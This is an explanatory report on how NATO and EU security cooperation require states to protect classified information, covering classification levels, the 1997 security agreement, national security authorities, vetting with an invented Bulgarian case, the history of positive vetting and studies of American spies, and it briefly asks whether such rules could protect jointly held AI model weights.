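# Protecting classified information as a condition of joining NATO and EU security cooperation

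## Why must a state prove it can keep secrets before others share theirs?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 European and North American states. Its members plan their defence together, which requires them to share secrets such as war plans, the weak points of weapons and reports from spies. A state must therefore show that it can protect these secrets before it joins. It needs a national security authority, which answers to the other members for the protection of their secrets. It must also vet the officials who will read them, sign a binding agreement to protect them and admit outside inspectors. The European Union (EU) has its own secrets and secrecy rules, and makes similar demands of those with whom it shares its secrets.

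Classified information is information that a government or organisation has formally marked as needing protection against disclosure. Governments also hold much other confidential information, such as tax returns, under different laws. The marking is useful because the people who read a document often don't know its author. A clerk in Lisbon can tell from the marking how to store a document written in Ottawa and who may see it.

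### The four levels

NATO classifies information by how much harm its disclosure would cause. The definitions and handling rules in the table come from NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012), which binds every member.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | How holders must treat it |
|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO | A registry tracks every document and counts its holdings each year; copying only in exceptional cases |
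| NATO SECRET | Grave damage to NATO | Registries log receipt and dispatch; recipients may copy, but must number and record the copies |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage to NATO | Readers need a clearance; no registry unless national rules require one |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Detriment to NATO's interests or effectiveness | Readers need a briefing but no clearance; a locked desk is enough |

NATO controls papers at its highest classification level much more closely than those at its lowest. For COSMIC TOP SECRET papers, each member may set up one or two central registries, whose officers keep a list, by name, of everyone with access. Once a year they check that each document is there and has the right number of pages, and the results go by 31 March to the NATO Office of Security, the part of NATO's international staff that oversees security policy. Nobody checks RESTRICTED papers, the lowest level,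 in this way. In January 1955 Norway pressed to abolish the RESTRICTED level because its definition was so vague that it might cause confusion, according to NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, an archival history. Other delegations disagreed and Norway withdrew the motion. The word COSMIC dates from the same years and also appeared on papers of lower grades until the members decided in 1955 to keep it for the highest.

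The issuer of a document judges how much harm its disclosure would cause and sets the classification level. A recipient who thinks the level is wrong can only raise it with the issuer. NATO also requires a new review of the level when a document combines information from several sources, because the combination may need a higher level than any of its parts.

### Clearance, need-to-know and originator control

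A security clearance is a state's formal finding that one of its nationals may have access to classified information up to a stated level. Each NATO member clears its own nationals, including those who go to work at NATO itself. The other members see a certificate and rely on it without reading the file behind it.

People with a security clearance may see classified information only if their work requires it, a rule known as need-to-know. NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, as amended in 1974, states that rank, appointment and clearance give no entitlement, and that someone must establish the need in each case. For example, a general who plans harbour defences has no right to read about submarine codes, whatever the general's rank or clearance.

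Originator control means that whoever supplied information decides who else may receive it and when it may be declassified. NATO treats a secret as the property of the state that contributed it. Recipients may not pass it to a country outside the alliance on their own authority or lower its classification without the originator's consent.

Originator control is weaker within NATO than the term suggests. Under the 1974 text, the originator chose a paper's first recipients, but members could then circulate it within NATO to those with a need to know, without consulting the originator. An originator can still prohibit copying, but NATO asks originators to do so as seldom as possible. So a secret that one ally shares with another may well reach a third ally's ministry that the first ally has never dealt with.

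### The problem of pooled secrets

The risk of a leak grows with the number of states that hold a document, and one careless state can raise it sharply. Suppose, with invented figures, that every member holds the document and has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is one minus 0.99 raised to the power of the number of members, which is about 11 per cent for twelve members and 28 per cent for 32. If one of the 32 is careless and has a 20 per cent chance of leaking it, the total rises to about 41 per cent. Even if the other 31 eliminated their own risk entirely, the total would still be 20 per cent.

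A hostile intelligence service looks for the office with the weakest security instead of trying them all at random, so a careless member probably matters even more than this calculation implies. The need-to-know rule reduces the risk by limiting how many places hold a document. If only five capitals receive it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the yearly risk is about 5 per cent. The rule exists largely for this reason, but it cannot help much with papers that every member needs, such as a common defence plan.

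A state that is careless with shared secrets may suffer little itself. If its defence ministry loses the plan for protecting a neighbour's coast, the neighbour is left vulnerable. Vaults, registries and vetting cost money every year, and much of the benefit goes to other countries, so a government that considered only its own budget would spend too little on them, even without bad faith.

Allies would have trouble noticing if a state handled their secrets carelessly. Ministries do not let foreigners inspect their files freely, and NATO's members guarded that privacy from the start. When they adopted a new security policy in March 1955, they stated that the Security Bureau, a small inspection and advisory body in NATO's staff, had no executive or other authority within national systems. The Bureau did examine how national civil agencies handled COSMIC papers. But according to NATO, when D.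 L. Stewart became head of the Bureau in 1956, Stewart proposed that national authorities inspect the secondary registries themselves and send in the results. Allies would then have to rely on a government's own report for much of what happened in its foreign ministry.

A leak is permanent. If a government discovers that an adversary has its plan, it can change the plan, with some disruption, but it cannot make the adversary forget what it learned. NATO can recall and burn papers, but it has much less control over what people remember. Under the 1974 rules, officials leaving a post with access to COSMIC TOP SECRET papers signed a certificate that they understood their continuing duty to protect what they had read. The alliance then had to rely on their word and on their country's criminal law.

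### Why entry is the moment of greatest leverage

Punishing the culprit after a leak does little good when the loss is permanent, hard to detect and borne by others, so it makes sense to check a state's safeguards beforehand. Members also have the most leverage before a candidate joins. NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024) explains that the allies invite a new member only by consensus, and that every one of them must then ratify the accession. Any single government can therefore hold it up. The candidate has no such power, and on joining it accepts all the policies and procedures the members have already adopted. Before it joins, an invited state must set up safeguards for the alliance's secrets and prepare its security and intelligence services to work with the NATO Office of Security.

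Once admitted, a state has a say in every decision that needs consensus, including those on security policy. The North Atlantic Treaty has no clause for expelling a member. The other members can withhold documents from a state they distrust, but each document they withhold weakens the joint planning for which they admitted it.

The leverage has limits even at its height. Each invitee submits a timetable of reforms, and NATO allows these to continue after accession, so a country can join before finishing the work and then lose its strongest reason to finish. A threat to refuse membership is also weak if the allies are unwilling to carry it out. NATO itself says that strategic considerations came first in its Cold War enlargements, and a candidate whose territory the allies badly want will know this. The accession talks can also be very short. Finland and Sweden completed theirs on 4 July 2022,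 less than seven weeks after applying, and the allies signed the accession protocols the next day. Both had worked closely with NATO for decades, so the talks probably confirmed a judgement the allies had already made.

Holders of secrets keep some leverage over a state after it joins. When NATO's Security Committee took up the revision of the security rules in the winter of 1954-55, it had reason to be quick because, according to NATO, a proposed agreement on sharing atomic information was waiting for the new rules. States that had been allies for years had to settle stricter procedures before they could see a new class of secret. The holders' bargaining power comes from what they have yet to share, so it is greatest with a newcomer.

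### The rules and the enlargements

The condition is nearly as old as the alliance. On 6 January 1950 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, approved a security agreement, which bound states to protect the classified information they received. The chiefs of staff signed it for their countries, except in the case of Iceland, which had none. The signatories promised to maintain the classification another party had given its information, to safeguard that information, to use it in production for military purposes only, and to disclose it to no other nation without the originator's consent. They also promised to prevent the loss of patent rights in what they received, so they were concerned about its commercial as well as its military value. The chiefs of staff of Greece and Turkey signed in 1951, the year before their countries became the first new members.

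The agreement required states to protect secrets but left much of the method open. Experience in 1950 and 1951 showed that the early regulations needed revision, and after an interim version in 1952, the Council adopted a thorough rewrite, C-M(55)15, on 2 March 1955. It took effect on 2 April and combined in one document the 1950 agreement, a set of basic principles and minimum standards, and detailed procedures for handling NATO's papers. Rules for industrial firms followed in 1958. C-M(55)15, with amendments, remained in force until 17 June 2002, when NATO replaced it with C-M(2002)49. NATO revised that policy in November 2020.

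Most states that had to meet these standards as a condition of entry joined after the Cold War. The accession dates below come from NATO.

| Accession | New members | Security policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1999 | Czechia, Hungary, Poland | C-M(55)15 |
| 29 March 2004 | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | C-M(2002)49 |
| 1 April 2009 | Albania, Croatia | C-M(2002)49 |
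| 5 June 2017 | Montenegro | C-M(2002)49 |
| 27 March 2020 | North Macedonia | C-M(2002)49 |
| 4 April 2023 | Finland | C-M(2002)49, as revised in 2020 |
| 7 March 2024 | Sweden | C-M(2002)49, as revised in 2020 |

The seven states that joined in 2004 were invited in Prague in November 2002, five months after NATO changed its policy, so they were preparing for membership while the standard was changing. Their past was a more awkward problem, because all fourteen countries that joined between 1999 and 2020 had lived under communist rule. In its 1974 text, NATO had told members to look with particular care at anyone who came from a communist country or had connections, even indirect ones, with its nationals. A generation later, NATO was asking the governments of such countries to decide which of their citizens could see its secrets.

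The entry conditions may have made states able to keep secrets, or they may only have produced the laws and offices that inspectors hoped to find, and the cases differ. This now matters for proposals for a joint AI lab, in which several states would develop the most advanced artificial intelligence together and jointly hold its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Would conditions like those NATO and the EU set for sharing documents be enough to protect the weights?

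## What must a state have in place to receive NATO secrets?

NATO's requirements begin with a short treaty, which each member joins under its own constitutional procedures. The detailed rules are in the security policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, which the North Atlantic Council adopts, and in directives on subjects such as computers. The Security Committee, where the members' national security authorities meet, approves the directives.

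This arrangement lets NATO change the detailed rules without asking every parliament to ratify them again. Amendments often pass by a silence procedure, under which a text takes effect unless a member objects before a deadline. The Council approved the twelfth amendment to the policy this way in 2015. A state that joins therefore also accepts that the rules will keep changing.

### The 1997 agreement

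The treaty is the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information*, dated 6 March 1997. It has nine articles, and its English text is on Likumi.lv, Latvia's official law site. It replaced the older security agreement in NATO document C-M(55)15 for each state that ratified it.

Article 1 carries over the older agreement's main duties. The parties must protect classified information that NATO produces or a member submits to NATO, keep its classification level, and obtain the originator's consent before disclosing it outside NATO. They may use the information only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty and the decisions made under it.

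The article also covers secrets that one member gives another directly, but only when it does so in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. If France sends Poland a report on a smuggling ring for reasons unrelated to NATO, the agreement does not protect it. Article 5 leaves members free to make other agreements about the secrets they originate, and France would have to rely on one of those.

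An annex defines information as knowledge that can be communicated in any form. Classified material includes machinery and weapons, even half-built ones. Documents include maps, sketches, carbon copies, ink ribbons and removable computer storage, so a ministry must protect the typewriter ribbon used for a secret letter as well as the letter itself.

Article 2 requires each party to have a national security authority for NATO activities and to apply standards that ensure "a common degree of protection". The standards themselves are in NATO's policy and directives, not in the agreement.

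Article 3 requires a state to clear its nationals before they take up official duties that require or may involve access to information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. The clearance procedure must consider the person's loyalty and trustworthiness. Members must also help one another with clearances on request, so Denmark could ask Italy for help in clearing a Dane who has worked there for ten years. Article 4 makes NATO's Secretary General responsible for applying the agreement within NATO's own organisation.

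Article 7 opens the agreement to new NATO members. A new member deposits a document of accession with the United States government, and the agreement takes effect for it thirty days later. Sweden deposited its document on 3 July 2024 and was bound by the agreement from 2 August, almost five months after it joined NATO, according to *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024) from its foreign ministry, Utrikesdepartementet. The agreement took effect for Latvia on 11 June 2004, more than two months after it joined NATO.

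Neither country was a party to the agreement on the day it joined NATO. Each still had obligations before it acceded, because a new member accepts NATO's existing policies when it joins. The dates suggest that the allies judge a candidate mainly by the preparations it makes before joining, rather than by its accession to this agreement.

A party can leave the agreement under Article 9 by giving a year's notice. The obligations it has already taken on continue after it leaves, so it would still have to protect the secrets it had received.

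### The work of the national security authority

C-M(2002)49-REV1 makes the national security authority responsible for all NATO secrets the state holds, whether military or civilian bodies keep them, at home or in its embassies. The authority makes sure that officials have clearances and that emergency plans exist to keep documents from hostile forces, for example if a mob storms an embassy. It also decides whether to open or close a central registry for COSMIC TOP SECRET documents.

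The authority must inspect every organisation in the country that holds NATO's secrets, and must inspect those holding COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL information at least every 24 months. ATOMAL is NATO's marking for nuclear information, which members exchange under a separate agreement. Article V of that agreement, also published on Likumi.lv, bars NATO and its members from ever protecting this information less strictly than the rules required on the day the agreement took effect, although NATO can relax much of its other security policy if the members agree.

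In Bulgaria, which joined NATO in 2004, a 2002 law gave this role to the State Commission on Information Security (DKSI). According to DKSI's *Първоначален брифинг за работа с класифицирана информация на НАТО*, a briefing for officials who are about to handle NATO papers, the commission runs the country's central NATO registry and oversees the smaller registries in ministries and other bodies. It vets people jointly with the security services and issues the certificates that foreign governments rely on. It also authorises visits by the foreign inspectors who check its work under international agreements, including NATO's.

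Bulgarian officials have to learn where NATO's rules differ from their own. DKSI warns that documents marked NATO UNCLASSIFIED are not public. They have no classification level, but NATO must review them before anyone publishes them. Some NATO rules encourage less secrecy than Bulgaria's. Bulgarian law sets a fixed period of protection for each classification level, whereas NATO wants holders to review whether a document still needs its level. DKSI reports that inspections confirmed the need for more flexibility on this point.

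#### Companies

Private firms do much of NATO's classified work, such as building its radars and writing its software. A firm needs a facility security clearance before it handles NATO information at CONFIDENTIAL or above on its premises. The national security authority, or a separate body that the state designates for industry, grants this clearance if it finds that the site has adequate safeguards. Employees who see the information also need personal clearances.

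NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015), a version of the industrial rules that the 2020 revision replaced, applied security requirements throughout the supply chain. A contractor had to take all the protective measures its national security authority prescribed, or lose the contract. Subcontractors needed the same clearances for work at the same levels. If a potential subcontractor came from a country outside NATO, the main contractor needed permission before opening negotiations. The authority that cleared a firm also had to make sure it would learn of later changes affecting the clearance, presumably including a sale to foreign owners.

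The 2015 rules tried to prevent security requirements from being used to shut out competitors. A firm without a facility clearance could still bid for a contract, but needed the clearance before winning it. Contracting bodies had to keep the information in their invitations at the lowest workable classification level so that uncleared firms could prepare a serious offer. These provisions matter most to firms in new member states, which are the least likely to hold clearances already.

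#### Computers

A state may process NATO's classified information only on accredited computer systems. Accreditation is a formal decision that a particular system is adequately protected in the place where it is used. NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024) sets the general requirements for communication and information systems (CIS). It binds NATO bodies, member states, and outside states and organisations whose systems handle NATO secrets.

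The directive lists five aims. Confidentiality means controlling who sees the information, and integrity means protecting it from improper changes. Availability means users can reach the information when they need it. Authentication establishes who or what is using the system, and non-repudiation means people who have handled information cannot credibly deny it later. Accreditation determines how much weight each aim has for a given system. If an air-defence network failed during an attack, people could die even if no secret leaked, so availability would matter a great deal there.

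After accreditation, the head of each organisation must still provide qualified security staff and regular audits, and have a plan for detecting and responding to incidents. Where a NATO network extends into a national ministry, NATO requires the two sides to agree formally on who secures which part. Without such an agreement, each side could assume that the other was handling tasks such as installing updates.

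#### Breaches

When someone loses a NATO document or shows it to the wrong person, C-M(2002)49-REV1 requires a prompt report to the responsible security authority. People who were not involved in the breach must then investigate it. If the information has or may have reached an unauthorised person, the national security authority informs the NATO Office of Security so that the originator can assess and limit the damage. The originator may need to change a code or withdraw a source, and has less time to do so if a state delays its report to avoid embarrassment.

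The duty to report a loss is hard to enforce, because the other members rely on the state with the most reason to keep quiet. Records of receipts and regular inspections help by making a loss harder to hide for long.

### Outside oversight and its limits

The NATO Office of Security surveys how members protect the alliance's secrets, advises their national security authorities, and coordinates the investigation of breaches that involve more than one country. It reports its findings to the Security Committee and the Secretary General. The Committee reviews the security policy, sends proposed changes to the Council, and considers security questions that the Council or a member refers to it.

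If a member's registry is badly run, the Office can tell that member's government and the others, but only the member can dismiss the registrar, seize the papers or order the ministry to pay for a new vault.

Neither the 1997 agreement nor C-M(2002)49-REV1 gives anyone the power to suspend a member's access to classified information. The agreement has no procedure for declaring a party in breach and sets no penalty. Article 9 allows a state to leave but gives the others no way to remove it.

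The agreement does not entitle a member to any particular document, so allies can withhold their own secrets from a member they distrust without breaking it. Barring that member from documents that belong to NATO as a whole would be harder, because a formal decision would presumably need consensus, and the distrusted member would have a vote.

### How the rules differ for partners

A partner is a state outside the alliance that works with it, for example by sending troops to a NATO operation. It may need some of the alliance's secrets, but it has no standing right to take part in the committees that produce them. C-M(2002)49-REV1 requires a partner to sign a security agreement with NATO. Before NATO releases anything, the NATO Office of Security must then certify that the partner can protect the information it will receive, and it surveys the partner at least every two years afterward. NATO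 can also accept a time-limited security assurance instead of the agreement, which is useful when an operation cannot wait for a treaty.

| | Member | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The 1997 agreement and NATO's security policy | A security agreement with NATO, or a time-limited security assurance |
| Before the first document | Preparations for accession; the 1997 agreement requires no certificate | Certification by the NATO Office of Security |
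| Regular checks | Inspections by its own national security authority, at least every 24 months for the most sensitive holdings; surveys by the Office | Surveys by the Office at least every two years |
| Access to a particular document | Need-to-know and the right clearance | Need-to-know and clearance, after the originator has consented to release |
| Computer systems | Accreditation under NATO's rules | Accreditation under NATO's rules |
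| Ending access | No power to suspend; allies can withhold their own secrets | NATO can stop approving releases |

Before a partner can receive NATO secrets, NATO must find the state fit to hold them, and the originator must then agree to release each document or class of documents. A member meets both conditions by joining, except where an originator has imposed a special limit.

A partner receives fewer secrets than a member, but it must pass a formal test before receiving any and expect outside inspections on a fixed schedule. This is understandable, since members take on a duty of mutual defence and would resent inspectors who treated them as suspects. It also means that outside checking does not increase with the damage a state could do.

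Many states work with NATO as partners before they become members. Croatia's Office of the National Security Council (UVNS) lists a security agreement with NATO, published in the official gazette in 2003, and the act ratifying the North Atlantic Treaty, published in 2009. Croatia had therefore dealt with NATO's rules as a partner for about six years before it joined. Such a country already has much of the system for protecting classified information in place, and membership gives it more documents and a vote on the rules.

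### One document's journey to a ministry desk

Suppose a NATO committee in Brussels finishes a NATO SECRET plan for clearing sea mines from Black Sea harbours, and an official in Bulgaria's defence ministry needs it. The steps below follow the rules in DKSI's briefing unless another source is named.

**Marking.** The committee's staff mark the classification of the document as a whole and then of each paragraph, as NATO has required since mid-2002. The official in Sofia can see which paragraphs are SECRET and which are only RESTRICTED, and can quote the RESTRICTED ones more freely.

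**Dispatch.** A registry at NATO headquarters logs the plan and prepares a receipt. An authorised courier, or a briefed official with courier papers, then carries the plan. The rules also allow registered post for SECRET documents. A COSMIC TOP SECRET paper must go through the registry system by an official courier service such as the diplomatic bag.

When the plan arrives, the central registry at DKSI signs the receipt, logs it and forwards the plan to the defence ministry's registry, which logs it again. If the plan doesn't reach one of the registries, the missing receipt will show where it disappeared.

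**Access.** Before handing over the plan, the ministry's registry checks that the official has a clearance for NATO SECRET, has had the security briefing and needs the plan for work. The rule also covers conversation, so if a colleague asks what the plan contains, the official must check the colleague's clearance and need to know before answering. The ministry keeps a list of clearances for these checks.

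**Storage.** The official keeps the plan in a protected room, separate from Bulgarian papers, though both can be in the same safe if they are in different drawers. The ministry changes the safe's combination at least once a year, and whenever someone who knows it leaves or the ministry suspects that an outsider has learned it.

**Use.** The official may type a summary for the minister, but only on a computer system accredited for NATO SECRET. The summary must be marked with the highest classification level of the NATO information in it and carry a notice that it contains such information. The official can copy the plan for colleagues who need it, unless the originator has forbidden this, and the registry tracks each copy like the original. The 2024 directive requires an agreement on who secures which part of a NATO network. If the plan comes over such a network instead of by courier, this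 agreement partly serves the purpose of the courier's receipt.

**Onward release.** If Georgia, a partner on the Black Sea, asks the ministry for the plan, neither the official nor the minister can decide whether to release it. Bulgaria must seek the originator's approval through the responsible NATO committee, even if Georgia already has a security agreement and a certificate.

**Destruction.** When the ministry no longer needs the plan, registry staff destroy it by an approved method and sign a certificate. They keep the certificate for at least five years, or ten if the paper was COSMIC TOP SECRET. If the plan turned up in Moscow four years later, investigators could find out who had signed for each copy and when it was destroyed, but it would be much harder to find out who had heard about the plan in conversation.

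## How is a person cleared, and why do other states accept the result?

The defence ministry official in Sofia could read the mine-clearing plan only after getting a clearance for NATO SECRET. Suppose she is Elena Petrova, a fictional 36-year-old engineer who joined the ministry three years ago after working in Italy. She has Bulgarian and Canadian passports, an uncle in Russia and a mortgage. NATO leaves it to Bulgaria to decide whether to clear her.

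NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (AC/35-D/2000-REV8) sets a minimum standard that Bulgaria, like every other NATO member, must meet when it makes this decision. The Security Committee issued the directive on 25 November 2020, after a general review of NATO's security policy.

### What the investigators look for

The directive lists fourteen grounds for concern about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. The table groups the main ones and shows what Bulgaria might find in each case.

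| Concern | What investigators look for | Elena's case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage ties | Spying, sabotage or terrorism, or links with people involved in them | Nothing |
| Deceit | Lies or deliberate omissions in the application | She forgot a short job in Milan, then corrected the form |
| Crime | Convictions, especially repeated ones | A speeding fine |
| Addiction | Dependence on alcohol or use of illegal drugs | Nothing |
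| Money | Serious debts, or wealth with no visible source | A mortgage, paid on time |
| Pressure | Relatives or other ties that a foreign service could exploit | An uncle in Russia, whom she telephones at New Year |

Investigators consider Elena's uncle in Russia because someone might threaten him to put pressure on her, not because she has done anything wrong. They have to judge how close the two are and whether she would report it if someone approached her. Two careful investigators, or two countries, could reach different conclusions.

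### How far back they look

For CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET, investigators must cover at least the last five years of the applicant's life. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, they must cover ten years, or seven if they also conduct interviews. NATO presumably accepts the shorter period because an interview with a former colleague, for example, may reveal a drinking problem or a grudge that isn't in any official record. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, investigators also examine the applicant's finances and verify education, employment and military service.

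A five-year inquiry covers the last two years that Elena spent in Italy, where the Bulgarian police have no records of their own. Bulgaria can ask Italy for help under the 1997 agreement. If Elena later needed COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance, the inquiry would go back to when she was 26, or only to when she was 29 if it included interviews.

Bulgaria clears Elena as its own national, but it has more to check because she also holds a Canadian passport. Canada is an ally, so Bulgaria can ask it to search its records. If her second passport were Russian, Bulgaria could hardly ask Moscow about her, because doing so would reveal to Russian intelligence that she was about to handle NATO secrets. Investigators would then know much less about her links to Russia, which would worry them most.

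### After the clearance

Elena gets her clearance. To renew it, Bulgaria must investigate her again within ten years for SECRET or five for COSMIC TOP SECRET. Because a person's circumstances can change in that time, NATO also expects aftercare, meaning continued checks on people who are already cleared. If Elena runs up gambling debts or starts a relationship with a foreign diplomat, she or her supervisor should tell the security staff without waiting for the renewal.

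Bulgaria can revoke her clearance if it learns something serious about her. Her superiors can stop showing her classified papers while the authority considers the case. Whether she can challenge a refusal or revocation in court depends on national law. Bulgaria's refusals to clear former communist intelligence officers caused a public dispute around the time it joined NATO.

### Why the other allies take Bulgaria's word

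When Elena attends a meeting in Brussels, Bulgaria confirms that she has a clearance, and her hosts admit her on that basis. Britain likewise confirms a decision it has already made. Sponsors request the NATO notification through an online portal, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a guide from UKSV, the government's main vetting body. If they need a COSMIC TOP SECRET certificate, they also send an email quoting the case number.

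The allies accept these decisions partly because they have no practical alternative. Bulgaria can search Bulgarian police files and talk to Elena's neighbours in their own language, while Portugal can do neither. Bulgaria would also be reluctant to send her medical history and the names of its informants to 31 foreign governments. If every member checked every other member's vetting system, the alliance would need 992 reviews. Instead, the allies rely on the common minimum and on the surveys by the NATO Office of Security. Each government also has an interest in accepting the others' certificates, because it wants them to accept its own.

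Elena's hosts in Brussels cannot tell from her certificate whether she passed easily or after a long argument about her uncle. Her government may also have reasons to be lenient, for example if it has only one engineer who understands the mines. And the system gives little protection if the person running a country's vetting is a spy, as Herman Simm was in Estonia.

### The officials who may need no clearance

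National law gives ministers, members of parliament and judges access to classified information, and a state may exempt them from needing a clearance. Elena's minister may therefore be able to read the plan without answering any of the questions Elena had to answer.

This protects democracy, because a security service that could refuse a clearance to an elected minister could in effect overturn the voters' choice. It might be tempted to do so if the minister proposed to cut its budget. Judges who hear cases against the service need similar protection. The need-to-know rule still applies to ministers and judges, though a junior registrar may find it hard to enforce against a minister.

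The exemption also means that some of the people with the widest access have had the least scrutiny. A minister can have debts, a drinking problem or relatives in Moscow, just as an engineer can. Voters and journalists may notice some of these, but they do not see police files or bank records. The other allies therefore depend on a country's politics, as well as its vetting, to keep unsuitable people from getting access.

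### How Britain came to accept positive vetting

In the late 1940s the allies disagreed about how much a state should find out about its own officials. The United States had started a loyalty programme in 1947 with active background investigations. Britain preferred to check existing records for adverse entries, which officials called negative vetting, and to have strict criminal penalties for leaks. Many in the British government found the American methods distasteful and doubted that they worked.

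Britain's position became hard to defend after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist. According to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, he had been a communist agitator in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. In 1942 he volunteered his services to the Soviet Union. From 1943 to 1945 he worked on the atomic bomb in the United States with the British team. He was already a spy when he arrived, but the Americans had accepted him because Britain vouched for him. He later headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment.

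The three-way atomic talks between the United States, Britain and Canada stopped when the police arrested Fuchs, according to *What's the context* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog. A British court sentenced him on 1 March 1950. The case did not end atomic co-operation, partly because the Americans knew they had spies of their own, but it gave them a strong argument for asking how Britain checked its scientists. According to Hansard (1950), the record of Parliament, the MP Somerset de Chair told the House of Commons that November that the cases of Fuchs and Bruno Pontecorvo, another Harwell physicist, had put "unfortunate stress" on relations with the United States. He suggested a joint security arrangement with the Americans and Canadians.

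Two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951. The Americans also made clear that Britain could not expect information about nuclear weapons without positive vetting, the active investigation of a person's background. Britain began to use positive vetting for a few posts in 1951 and announced it in 1952. The government admitted that the method was foreign to British tradition, but argued that the safety of the state had to come first.

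#### What the three governments found

American, British and French officials must already have been working on a common standard when Burgess and Maclean disappeared. The Tripartite Security Working Group (1952) approved its first set of principles ten days later, on 4 June 1951, after comparing the three countries' rules. The principles required a clearance for everyone with access to information above RESTRICTED. The three delegations wanted enough confidence in each other's security to exchange information more freely.

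In the autumn of 1952 the delegations visited Washington, London and Paris to see how each government applied the principles. They toured aircraft factories, watched police dogs at work and inspected the FBI's filing system. Britain described its new procedure for the most vital posts:

- The candidate filled in a questionnaire and named two referees, to whom the department wrote.
- Officials studied the candidate's records, including superiors' confidential reports, for signs of a weak character.
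- Investigators made inquiries in person in a minority of cases, usually when they could not get the information any other way.

The British noted that candidates now took part in their own clearance. They also hoped that, because the procedure was open, members of the public would volunteer information they had previously kept to themselves.

The American and French visitors thought Britain still relied too much on checking names against the files of the Security Service (MI5) and made too few inquiries in person. They wanted positive vetting for everyone with access to TOP SECRET information, except "well-known officials". The British and French thought American screening was too comprehensive and might distract attention from the cases that mattered.

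France's difficulty was that it had no law allowing the state to dismiss civil servants for their political opinions. In January 1952 its prime minister therefore told ministers to use whatever rules they had against subversive officials, and to move those they could not dismiss away from secret work. The three countries could agree on what sort of person to trust even though their powers to deal with officials they distrusted differed widely.

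#### From three countries to the alliance

The three delegations recommended that their governments study whether the other NATO countries would accept the same principles. Early versions of NATO's policy had no rule on positive vetting because Britain had objected. But the policy NATO adopted in March 1955 relied on positive vetting, and it described the character required of a cleared person in almost the same words as the three-country standard.

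States could agree on a common standard for vetting people without sharing their files on them. In October 1954 an MP asked the Home Secretary, Gwilym Lloyd George, about an agreement with France and the United States to provide information in cases of alleged subversion. According to Hansard (1954), Lloyd George knew of no such agreement, only an informal one to work to common standards of reliability. NATO members still follow common vetting standards while keeping their own files.

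Compliance with the 1951 agreement was easier to check than compliance with NATO's is today. The three governments involved could visit each other's agencies and criticise what they saw, and they promised to discuss the criticisms at their next meeting. Britain also had a strong reason to heed American criticism, because it wanted US nuclear secrets.

### How well does vetting predict betrayal?

The best public evidence comes from studies of American spies by a research centre of the US Department of Defense. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analysed 150 people, most of them convicted in court. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the analysis to 209. Both studies rely mainly on press reports and other open sources, so they omit spies who have not been caught or whose cases remain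 secret.

Of the 209, 138 held a security clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the sources were unclear about nine. Twenty-one of the 62 without a clearance worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets. The share without a clearance rose from 18 per cent of those who started before 1980 to 43 per cent of those who started in 1990 or later.

These figures do not show that vetting fails. Most people who can steal secrets have a clearance because their jobs require one, so most spies will have one too, however good the vetting is. To measure the value of vetting, researchers would need to know how many of the people turned away would have become spies if cleared, which nobody can observe.

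#### When they turned

Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. Most of the spies they studied had passed their checks before they decided to betray anything, so even a perfect investigation of their past might have found nothing. A quarter had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they first tried to spy. At least six passed a further screening and kept their clearances while they were spying.

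Some of the most successful spies intended to spy from the start. Cuban intelligence told Kendall Myers, an American academic, to look for work in Washington that would give him access to secrets. He got a job at the State Department and a clearance, which the department later raised to Top Secret. Herbig recounts that Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years. In March 1985, Ana Montes went to Cuba for intelligence training that included practice in taking lie-detector tests. She then became the leading official on Cuba in the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Vetting at entry should be most useful against people like these, but the training in Cuba had helped prepare Montes for it.

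#### What moved them

Money was the main motive for 84 of the 150 people in the 2002 study, divided loyalties for 25, disgruntlement for 20 and a wish to please someone for 14. Coercion was the main motive for only five. Money was less dominant among those who began in 1990 or later, motivating 28 per cent of them, while divided loyalties motivated 22 per cent.

Herbig and Wiskoff's data give some support to NATO's concern with debts. Half of the 64 cases for which they had details of the financial motive involved debt. Richard Miller, for example, was an FBI agent with eight children who was struggling to pay his mortgage when a Russian couple recruited him.

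Foreign ties may give a foreign service a way to meet and befriend someone more often than a way to threaten them. Only five spies in 150 acted mainly under coercion, fewer than one would expect if threats to relatives such as Elena's uncle were the main danger. But among American spies with relatives, friends or business abroad, foreign intelligence services had recruited two in five, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. Herbig and Wiskoff warn against distrusting everyone with foreign connections, since the recruits were a tiny group among millions of people with access to secrets.

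Investigators have difficulty finding other motives in advance. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, blamed his spying partly on his anger at a transfer to New York, where he could not live comfortably on his pay. A check at the start of his career could not have found this grievance because he did not yet have it. He broke off contact with the Russians in 1992 and later worked in personnel security.

#### Why so many alarms are false

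Four in five of the 150 spies had shown behaviour or been in circumstances that American vetting rules treat as a concern. For example, debts had made 39 per cent willing to sell secrets, and 27 per cent drank too much. But Herbig and Wiskoff had no figures for how many loyal people with clearances had the same problems, and they concluded that such factors "cannot by themselves predict espionage".

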